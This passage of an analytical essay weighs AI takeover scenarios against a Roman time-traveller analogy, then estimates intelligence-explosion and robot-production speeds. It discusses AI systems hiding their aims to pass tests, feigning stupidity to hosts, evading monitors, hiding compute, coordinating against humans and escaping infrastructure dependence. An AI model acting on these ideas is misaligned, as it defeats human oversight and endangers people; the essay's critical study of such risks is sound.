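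He suggested picturing them as a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. This is like the Roman question, except that the travellers never land but can write to everyone in the empire.

The figures look different today. Several hundred million copies running for a year is about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, so Karnofsky's estimate implies that training takes as much computing as 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running. Present-day language models have a much smaller ratio. The leading companies rarely publish the necessary numbers, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024:

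- The model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and training it took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.
- Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> in all.
- The same amount of computing could therefore produce about 47 trillion tokens.
- A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks, would produce about 1.6 billion in a year.

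The computing power used to train Llama 3.1 could run about 30,000 copies of the model for a year, roughly one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The model was also well below human level.

But AI companies now have many more computers than a single training run uses, so we can also estimate the number of AI minds from the world's hardware. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about that many, and the world's data centres now contain the equivalent of well over ten million of them. Somebody with the right software who used every chip only for this could run roughly ten million minds at human speed. Carlsmith thought the true requirement might be a hundred times higher or lower, so this is only a rough estimate.

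Ten million is about 0.2% of the world's working-age population. That would be an extraordinarily large research staff, but far smaller than the population "in the same ballpark" as humanity that Karnofsky wanted readers to worry about. If the number of chips doubled every year, there would be enough for more than 300 million minds after five years, so his figure could be reached in the early 2030s. He noted that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived after 2036. People who expect it very soon should therefore expect fewer copies at first. They should also put more weight on his second step, in which the copies earn money and acquire more computers, which their hosts would be more likely to notice.

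Copies would also make more reliable governors than the local commanders travellers would depend on, because each would begin with the same knowledge as the original and presumably the same aims. But because the copies would be so alike, a way to detect or deceive one would probably work against all the others.

### Fast minds in a slow world

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), which one of Kruel's critics cited, puts the reader in the AI system's position. In it, humanity is the fast mind, and its hosts are the slow beings who make the stars flicker.

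The flickering encodes pictures of the senders' world, with ten years between pictures. Physicists need only a few of them to deduce the main laws of the senders' five-dimensional universe. After thousands of years, people realise that the senders are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright, and that our universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computer. They decide to act stupid as well, so that the senders will not notice their own mistake.

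Eventually humanity persuades the senders to connect it to their internet. It reads their physics papers and learns more from their experiments than they did. Then it sends designs to their laboratories and pays an unsuspecting helper to mix the products, which assemble themselves into microscopic machines. By then, three days have passed for the senders since they began talking to humanity, and half a billion years have passed for humanity.

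Yudkowsky wanted to show that a better thinker could learn much more from each observation than people do. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one possibility. It could not confirm the theory from the video, because near the Earth's surface Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. It would still need better instruments, or measurements that somebody else had made.

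The story also assumes a far larger difference in speed than Kokotajlo expected. Fitting half a billion years into three days means thinking about 60 billion times as fast as the hosts, whereas he expected superintelligences to think 50 or 100 times as fast as people. At 100 times human speed, an AI system could do 300 days of thinking in three days, and at 1,000 times it could do about eight years. Either speed would be a great advantage in a negotiation, a fraud or a computer attack, where the other side may take hours to reply, but neither would make a month-long experiment finish sooner.

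Yudkowsky's senders are unusually careless. As far as the reader can tell, they never look inside their computer to see what humanity is planning, and they have no other AI system to check on it. Even so, humanity cannot build anything until it can use the senders' laboratories and has one of their people working for it. The same plan would fail in Rome, however long the travellers had to think, because Rome had no laboratories where anyone could carry out the instructions.

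### Plans the hosts cannot judge

In *strong uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work about AI, Yudkowsky considers how people of the tenth century might cool a house. They could suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would never suggest an air conditioner, which compresses a gas so that it heats up, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. Even if somebody imagined the exact design, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure affects a gas's temperature.

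In interviews, Yudkowsky has also imagined sending the design back in time. People could follow every instruction correctly and still be surprised when cold air came out. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can make plans like this, which others would not expect to work even after seeing them in full. Its hosts could not tell what such plans would do just by reading them in advance.

Grace's argument suggests that the surprise would never happen in the tenth century, because smiths then could not have made airtight copper tubing, an electric motor or a supply of electricity. The example works much better for an AI system today. Modern laboratory workers can make a molecule from a list of instructions without knowing what it will do, so hosts with advanced factories could build something they did not understand.

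Yudkowsky also gives reasons to think such surprises have limits. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no superintelligence could use one to turn lead into gold. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no aliens have come here. In noughts and crosses, even the cleverest player cannot beat someone who plays correctly. He thinks surprises are more likely in areas people understand poorly, such as human psychology. If he is right, people should worry more about what an AI system might persuade them to do than about whether it will break the known laws of physics.

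Yudkowsky returned to comparisons across time in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the newer name of the charity that Kruel criticised. In the chapter "We'd Lose", which Lincoln Quirk quotes in his review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they expect a superintelligence to use technology that people did not know was possible, and say it would "be like the Aztecs facing down guns". They also imagine teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes another passage, which compares a war between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".

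These comparisons are less helpful than they look. Cortés's guns helped him less than his horses did, and much less than his hundred thousand allies. The modern military that meets the cavalry regiment already has its tanks, ammunition and fuel, as does the Germany of 1939 that Kokotajlo imagined fighting the world of 1910. These two examples show what happens once one side has far better weapons, which hardly anyone disputes. People disagree about whether an AI system could get such weapons before anybody stopped it.

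Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument that does not depend on weapons. Predicting where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water is what they term a "hard call", while predicting that the ice will melt is an "easy call". In the same way, they think it is impossible to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity but easy to see that it would. Chess programs seem to support them, since a beginner can be sure of losing to one without being able to predict any of its moves. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and an ordinary club player can beat it if it starts without its queen and both rooks. The easy call is therefore safe only if the superintelligence starts with enough resources, and how much is enough depends on how much better than humans it is at using them.

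### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that writers on superintelligence tend to confuse intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change the environment. They point out that people today are biologically almost the same as people in ancient times, but can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. In a sense, they say, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

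Their view fits the Roman examples well, since the travellers' success depends largely on what they can build or carry. It also implies that an AI system's hosts could gain power by using AI tools themselves, much as the Mapuche did by learning to fight cavalry and later using horses of their own.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are about three times as large as theirs, and only we have spacecraft. On this view, intelligence produces technology, so a greater intelligence would produce more of it.

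Narayanan and Kapoor compare people who have the same brains but different technology, so their example doesn't show what a better brain would achieve. The chimpanzee comparison does involve different brains, but it doesn't support the idea that better brains quickly bring power. Humans have had roughly their present brains for at least 200,000 years and spent about 95% of that time without farming. An AI system would not need to wait as long, because the tools already exist. But its first advantage over a Stone Age genius would then come from human technology, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

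They also doubt that people would give an untested system much power. A company would want an AI system to do well in less important jobs before trusting it with serious decisions, and a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail those early tests. This is a good reply to the fear of a powerful but foolish machine, but it is less reassuring about a system that understands what people want and hides its own aims, because such a system would try to pass the tests.

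### Hosts who control the switch

No Roman could know what a traveller was thinking. An AI company can keep records of everything its system writes, put the same copy through thousands of invented situations, and erase its memory after each one. With the same powers, the Senate could offer a traveller the chance to seize the treasury, see what he did, then reset the day and offer it again in a slightly different way. To avoid being caught, a traveller who wanted to conquer Rome would have to refuse every time or recognise when the offer was real.

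Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to check a more powerful system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. He also notes that Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gets past a series of barriers that more careful people could have strengthened. For example, it steals a copy of itself, which better security might have prevented. But people would have to act on any signs of malice they found, and a company that is losing a race may be slow to do so.

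Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to shut down servers would make things harder for a hostile population of AI systems, but this doesn't reassure him much. He expects that companies would have made the systems part of the whole economy by the time they acted, and that the systems might be operating robots and weapons. He compares their position to the start of a revolution, when most people don't attack the government until they see a chance of winning together. In the meantime, the systems could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, and the authorities might think this was an ordinary business.

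He thinks a modest amount of property could hide a huge population of AI minds, but the electricity supply suggests a limit. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. If each chip ran one mind at human speed, a million minds would need 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A hidden site with the power supply of a large factory, say 10 megawatts, could run about 7,000. Newer chips and better software could raise that number many times over, but it would be hard to conceal the electricity use of hundreds of millions of minds from the power company.

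Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the most extreme answer to the problem of the switch. He argues that a sufficiently capable system could become independent of human infrastructure without difficulty. In his usual example, it gets commercial laboratories to make the first parts of a microscopic factory, much as humanity does in his story. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict a protein's folded shape, but that he has heard this less often since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to do it very well in 2020.

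He is right that those critics were too confident. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out in the laboratory over half a century. Nobody has a similar collection of working microscopic factories for an AI system to study. Without such examples, the system would depend on people for years while it built an ordinary robot economy, and Kokotajlo expects a hostile system to behave well during that time. This dependence gives its human hosts real power, but only if they realise they need to use it before the dependence ends.

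### Rivals that are nearly as capable

The Roman examples usually involve one group of travellers, but AI companies tend to be only months apart in capability. The equivalent would be a second group that reached Rome soon after the first and offered to help the Senate. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

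He sees this as a reason for alarm, because one careless developer among six would be enough, but it could also protect people. Kraus argues that by the time a superintelligence existed, there could be billions of highly capable AI agents that would oppose a takeover by any single system. They could search for its hidden copies, defend computers and help invent countermeasures.

Karnofsky thinks this balance of power would fail if the AI systems had more in common with each other than with people and agreed to work together. Each new rival system would then strengthen the AI side against humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar, because they do not think humans know how to make any of the systems loyal. Kraus replies that loyalty might be easier to achieve than they believe and may not have to be perfect to prevent a conspiracy on that scale.

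A superintelligence surrounded by slightly weaker systems would be in a similar position to Cortés among the Tlaxcalans, who could have destroyed him but joined him instead. Nobody can predict which side the weaker systems would take, though their choice would matter less if the superintelligence had a very large lead.

### No textbook from the future

Travellers can remember that penicillin comes from a mould. No AI system can remember a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because nobody has found one.

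In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about making a superintelligence safe, but he thinks people could probably do it in six months with a textbook from 100 years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. If the textbook replaced a century of research, this hindsight would make progress 200 times as fast. His point was about safety, and he did not offer this as a measurement. But a superintelligence trying to invent new technology would have no such textbook either, and would have to do some of the research itself.

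An AI system could sometimes gain new knowledge very quickly. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go within about a day by playing against itself, without studying human games. This was possible because the rules of Go are exact and a computer can simulate millions of games. Parts of mathematics and programming are similar, since a computer can check whether a proof or a program works. A new drug is different, because researchers still have to find out what it does inside a living body.

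The lack of a textbook would therefore hinder an AI system only a little in software but a great deal in medicine or manufacturing. It would also matter less for conquest, which Kokotajlo thought might need no new physical technology.

### What the AI system wants

Karnofsky assumes the motive, as in the thought experiment. He asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether the systems would succeed. He thinks we should worry if they would succeed, even before discussing motives, because few other things could end civilisation if they tried.

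Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence probably would have dangerous aims. Training rewards a system for behaving in certain ways, but it does not let engineers choose exactly what the system will want. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and had children, and produced people who love ice cream. Someone who watched our ancestors looking for food would have had trouble predicting ice cream. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange aims that it can achieve better without us.

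Kraus doubts that evolution is a close enough comparison. Human evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes, whereas AI companies can do all of this. They also have to sell useful products and obey the law. He does not claim that this makes the problem easy, and he thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is.

Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less convinced that it would choose to. For example, if there were an 80% chance that it could win and a 10% chance that it would try if it could, the chance of defeat would be 8%. The thought experiment can help estimate only the first of these probabilities. Quirk would oppose building superintelligence whether the chance that it turned on us was 10%, 50% or 90%.

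An AI system could also help with a conquest without wanting to conquer anyone. If it obeyed an owner who wanted to seize power, its abilities would endanger its hosts about as much as if it wanted power itself. Making AI systems obedient would not prevent this, although it might make it easier to find out whose plan it was.

The table below lists the differences, with a judgement of how much each matters. "Stronger" means an AI system would be better placed than a traveller to gain power.

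| Difference | Direction | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories, networks and people for hire already exist | Stronger | Very high, but lower for inventions far beyond today's technology |
| It can copy itself | Stronger | High, and rising with the number of chips |
| It thinks faster than its hosts | Stronger | High for computer attacks and negotiation, lower for physical experiments |
| It knows the hosts' language and records | Stronger | Medium, mostly at the beginning |
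| Its hosts built it and can watch and test it | Weaker | High, if they act on what they find |
| Its hosts supply its electricity and hardware | Weaker | Very high until robots can replace them |
| Rival AI systems may be nearly as capable | Weaker if they help people, stronger if they join it | High, unless its lead is very large |
| It has no record of the future | Weaker | High for new physical technology, low for software |
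| Its aims are in dispute | Makes an attempt less certain, but not less likely to succeed | Very high for the overall risk |

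## What the comparison says about the speed of an intelligence explosion

In the software loop, AI systems improve AI software on existing computers. A better training method can run on the computers a company already owns, and the system it produces may help find the next method. In the industrial loop, machines and factories build more machines and factories, including the chip plants that would make more computers available for the software loop.

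Travellers in Rome could start only the industrial loop. They couldn't rewrite their own brains, so after ten years they would be more experienced but no cleverer. Founding a school would be the closest they could get to the software loop, and its pupils would take years to grow up. The Roman case is therefore useful for thinking about how fast an economy can grow under clever direction, but it has little bearing on how fast an AI system could get cleverer.

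In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the software loop to start first and run faster. Companies have far more records of office work than of manual work, so it is easier to train AI systems to do office work. A company that trains a powerful system can also run millions of copies almost at once, whereas a company that designs a perfect robot would need years to build a million.

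However, the industrial loop might be more dependable than the software one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One likely reason is that a factory can double output by building a copy of itself, without anyone having a new idea, whereas AI researchers have to keep finding new improvements to make progress.

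### Fast thinkers and slow experiments

How much a fast thinker gains depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a share *t* of a project's time goes on thinking, and the rest goes on things that nobody can hurry, such as firing a kiln or waiting to see whether a patient relapses. If thinking becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *t*) + *t*/*k*)

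The table uses 50, the lower of Kokotajlo's two figures for superintelligences.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up at 50 times human speed | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

The first row matches the travellers' furnace, where working out what went wrong took two weeks of every eight. In a project that is half thinking, going from 50 to 100 times human thinking speed would barely shorten the project. Alexander suggests that better simulation could cut physical testing from 50% of engineering work to 10%. That would help far more, because it would move a project from the second row to the third.

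Some tasks are almost entirely thinking and talking, and organising a large workforce of AI systems may be one. Patel doubted that hundreds of thousands of copies could quickly learn to work together, because people took a very long time to invent joint-stock companies and modern states. AI 2027 allows six to eight months for this, while Patel suggested five years. Kokotajlo answered that five years at 50 times human speed is 250 years of experience, enough for "empires to rise and fall". He also expected the systems to start by borrowing from successful human institutions. His answer is convincing if the copies can learn what they need by practising with each other, but less so if they have to wait for results from the outside world.

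AI research has slow parts too. Training a large model takes weeks or months on a given number of chips, however fast the researchers think.

### When computers run short

Economists use a second formula for work that needs two inputs at once. Let *L* be research labour, from people or AI systems, *K* the computing power available for experiments, and *Y* the research that results:

*Y* = (0.5*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5*K*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

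The number ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more a shortage of either one holds back the work. In the table, computing power stays at 1 while labour rises from 1 to 1,000.

| ρ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
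| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Close to 0 | 32 | No limit |

At ρ = −1, the first tenfold increase in labour raises output to 1.8 times its starting level, and the next hundredfold increase raises it only to about 2 times. Two people could therefore agree that AI will give a company a thousand times as much research labour, yet disagree about whether its research will go twice or thirty times as fast.

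Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their findings as inconclusive.

Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power. According to Patel, they said about a third of the usual amount. In the formula above, that implies a ρ of about 0.46, at which a thousand times the labour would produce about 240 times the research. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder at Mechanize, objected to such answers because a researcher who loses most of their computing power can still use discoveries by people who kept theirs. Nobody has observed how much progress a whole industry makes with a thirtieth of its computing power.

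### Upgrading the whole economy together

In a 2025 interview with Patel, who has invested in their company, Erdil and Besiroglu argued more broadly that a shortage of good reasoning isn't the main limit on economic growth. In their account, the Industrial Revolution depended on changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities that happened together and supported each other. They expect AI to transform the economy in a similar way, with supply chains, factories and demand for new products growing along with the AI systems.

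Erdil's example was the light bulb. The basic idea is simple because a hot enough object glows, but Thomas Edison had to test a great many filaments to find one that lasted, then build power stations and lay cables because American homes had no electricity. Patel's example was building an iPhone in the year 1000. He said it was unclear how anyone could do that without recreating most of the technologies in between. Erdil also compared one-sided growth to an army with excellent leaders and only 100 soldiers, which resembles the situation of Kruel's hundred experts in Rome.

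The two men applied the same reasoning to the software loop. Besiroglu said that ordinary software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly the same rate as hardware, and that AI algorithms started improving faster when companies began using much more computing power. Important discoveries also tend to come from companies with many chips, and several of these discoveries were new ways to use chips well. He thought this suggested that algorithms would not keep improving quickly if the supply of chips stopped growing.

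Patel objected, as Kokotajlo had, that companies with fewer chips had sometimes beaten companies with more. Erdil replied that this is to be expected when research labour and computing power both matter, because a company that wastes its chips can lose to a better-run company with fewer. His reply defends the theory, but it also means that the success of small companies is weak evidence of what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold and computing power did not.

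Erdil and Besiroglu's doubts about the software loop depend partly on when they expect advanced AI. Erdil thought AI would be able to do every remote job by around 2045, and Besiroglu thought it would happen about five years earlier. But when Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high". Human-level AI that early would have needed relatively little computing power, so much of the progress must have come from better software. By his reasoning, unexpectedly fast AI progress should make the software loop more plausible.

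They also expect economic growth of perhaps 30% a year or more once AI can replace workers. At 30%, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years. China grew by around 10% a year for long periods by adding machines and adopting new technology, but its workforce did not grow nearly as fast. With AI, the supply of workers could grow alongside the supply of machines.

Besiroglu supported this with a rough calculation. An H100 chip running software as capable as a person could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year at American wages. The chip costs about $30,000, so it would pay for itself in less than a year. Its owner could then buy another, and the number of digital workers would double about once a year. The calculation assumes that wages would stay the same as millions of digital workers joined the market and that chip factories could keep up with orders, and both assumptions would become harder to defend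 with every doubling.

Erdil said a self-contained city of robot factories in the desert "looks much more plausible than a software-only singularity". He still thought one city would be too small, because the chip industry depends on materials and equipment from all over the world. He and Besiroglu therefore agree with Kokotajlo that the industrial loop could be very powerful, but they disagree with him about how soon it will start and whether AI systems would have any reason to build a separate economy when they could use the existing one.

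### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simple test for the software loop, which is whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips stays the same. If it does, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, which leads to another doubling, and so on until something else limits progress.

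The table shows how much the answer matters, assuming that AI systems do all the research, that research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings in quality each time total research doubles | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
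| 0.5 | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 16 years |

According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research leave a good chance that the true figure is above one, though it could be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues made a fuller attempt in September 2026. They divided the loop into three links and multiplied the strengths of the links. If the product were greater than one, progress would keep speeding up without additional people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

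The first link is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. They set its strength at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI systems' capability rises when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They know least about the third link, which is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable. For the product of the three strengths to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

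They then looked at actual productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

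They think the engineers' estimate was probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the first link could be stronger than they assumed. They cite another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, and a survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. The next table applies their method to these figures, keeping everything else the same.

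| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Strength of the loop if AI doubled productivity | Strength if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tenfold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only one of the four combinations is above one, and it uses the most generous figure for each input. The higher figures for the first link may also be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year, each unit of it has achieved less than the tenfold rows assume. The calculation supports "probably not yet", but it is uncertain enough that modestly better AI systems or data could reverse that conclusion.

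A loop that passes the test at first might later fail it. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI systems learn to do one of them a thousand times more efficiently. The total computing power needed falls by only about half, because the other step still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It works like the second formula with ρ at −1.

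Some algorithms also help only when there is enough computing power to use them. In an extreme example from the paper, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. With computing power at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power, so the software loop stalls until the industrial loop produces more chips.

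Cunningham and colleagues think progress would probably accelerate first in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems might then rapidly get better at raising AI benchmark scores while remaining much less useful for running a factory or a hospital. This narrow intelligence explosion could give an AI company many new proofs and programs before it led to any new medicines.

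AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. It has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The first formula shows how both reports can be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Alexander recalled that in AI 2027, AI systems speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold by around March 2027. Reaching that speedup from less than a sustained doubling in autumn 2026 would require a very sharp change.

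Choosing what to research may be less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This matters for Alexander's point about research taste because a system that chooses better experiments needs less computing power to make the same progress.

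### One year or ten to a robot economy

The industrial loop needs robots that can do the work of people. Kokotajlo asked Patel to imagine that superintelligence arrived in early 2028 and that the US president wanted to use it throughout the economy. He then asked when there would be enough automated factories for the machines to keep running and expanding if every human died. Patel said he would have to think about the numbers, but suggested perhaps 2040. Kokotajlo rounded this to ten years, compared with his own estimate of one year.

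Kokotajlo was less sure how quickly more exotic inventions such as nanobots would follow, but said the outcome of his scenario did not depend on them.

Alexander and Kokotajlo got their one-year estimate by assuming that superintelligences could be three times as fast as the wartime bomber factories, which took three years. If the only gain came from minds that think 50 times as fast as people, a threefold speed-up would require about 68% of the original time to have been spent on thinking, planning and paperwork. That share may be roughly right for a wartime bureaucracy, and better planning could also have prevented some mistakes in the physical work. But they did not break down how the three years were spent.

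They expected factories to be making a million robots a month by the end of that year. That is about seven times Tesla's output of cars, which was about 1.8 million in 2024, or roughly 150,000 a month. Alexander put the multiple at about four. Although he was defending the timetable, he gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario describes, and said the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median.

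In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A million a month, or 12 million a year, would be 750 times as many. They asked how quickly factories could be producing humanoids by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
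|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if suppliers expand aggressively |
| More than 15 million | Would need things to go unusually well |

The AI 2027 figure falls between the last two rows, but it arrives after one year instead of three.

The factories fit a one-year schedule fairly well. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Tesla's Shanghai factory went from breaking ground to trial production in eight. The parts are a bigger problem. Humanoids need reducers, precise gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak motion into the slow, strong motion a joint needs. Existing output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable reducer were used for them. Suppliers would have to make about 24 times as many to support a million robots a month. Denain and Rivière think an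 increase of 10 to 30 times is plausible by 2030 if demand is high enough. Reducers illustrate Erdil's point that a supply chain has to grow along with the factory at the end of it.

Wartime records also suggest that one year is too short. Denain and Rivière expect output of about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, and 12 million is 60 times that. Once the war created demand, American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, a rate at which a sixtyfold increase would take about four years. Production of synthetic rubber, the fastest case in their main comparison, grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, which would shorten that to about two years and eight months.

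These estimates assume that ordinary people would be in charge and leave out robots that help build robots, so superintelligent managers might do better. But an economy making a million robots a month would still be far from self-sufficient. A year's output would be about 12 million machines, roughly the number of people who work in American manufacturing, and those machines would also have to run mines, power stations and chip plants, and make spare parts for each other. The evidence seems to support three or four years better than one for reaching a million robots a month, and an economy that could survive without people would probably take longer. That is closer to Kokotajlo's estimate than to the time Europe took to industrialise, but it would give people more time to notice what was happening than AI 2027 does.

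### How fast factories could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to go through three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. They estimate that better-instructed workers could double output, that better-run companies could triple it, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. They round the combined effect to about tenfold. This stage most resembles Rome, because the travellers would also have to rely on other people to do the physical work. The first doubling should be treated with caution, because language models did little for novices in the laboratory trial.

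In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double, assuming present-day physical technology and plenty of AI systems to control the machines.

- American manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Better management and working through the night could cut this to a year or less.
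- A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, could do $240,000 worth of manual labour a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises this to between one and two years, and saving on human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

Both methods compare amounts of money, so they can miss a physical shortage such as the one in reducers. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

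If robots got cheaper as factories made more of them, their number would double once a year at first and then faster. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. After twelve doublings, or about five years and eight months, there would be about 4,000 times as many robots as at the start. If this pattern continued, their number would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to slow growth before then.

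The third stage depends on very small machines, since small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that the industrial loop could eventually double in days or weeks. Flies and rats show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to make computer chips, as the industrial loop would.

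Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, got a similar answer for the second stage using another method. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he describes estimating growth from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They roughly trace a modern production chain, including how much steel a machine factory needs and how much electricity the steelworks needs. He found that if labour were free, the economy could double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

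Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That seems fair, because the tables describe factories that already work. New factories usually need adjustment, and Japan's Yawata steelworks took three years to run properly even with German equipment. If every new robot factory took that long to start producing, a doubling time of 12 months would become about 29 months.
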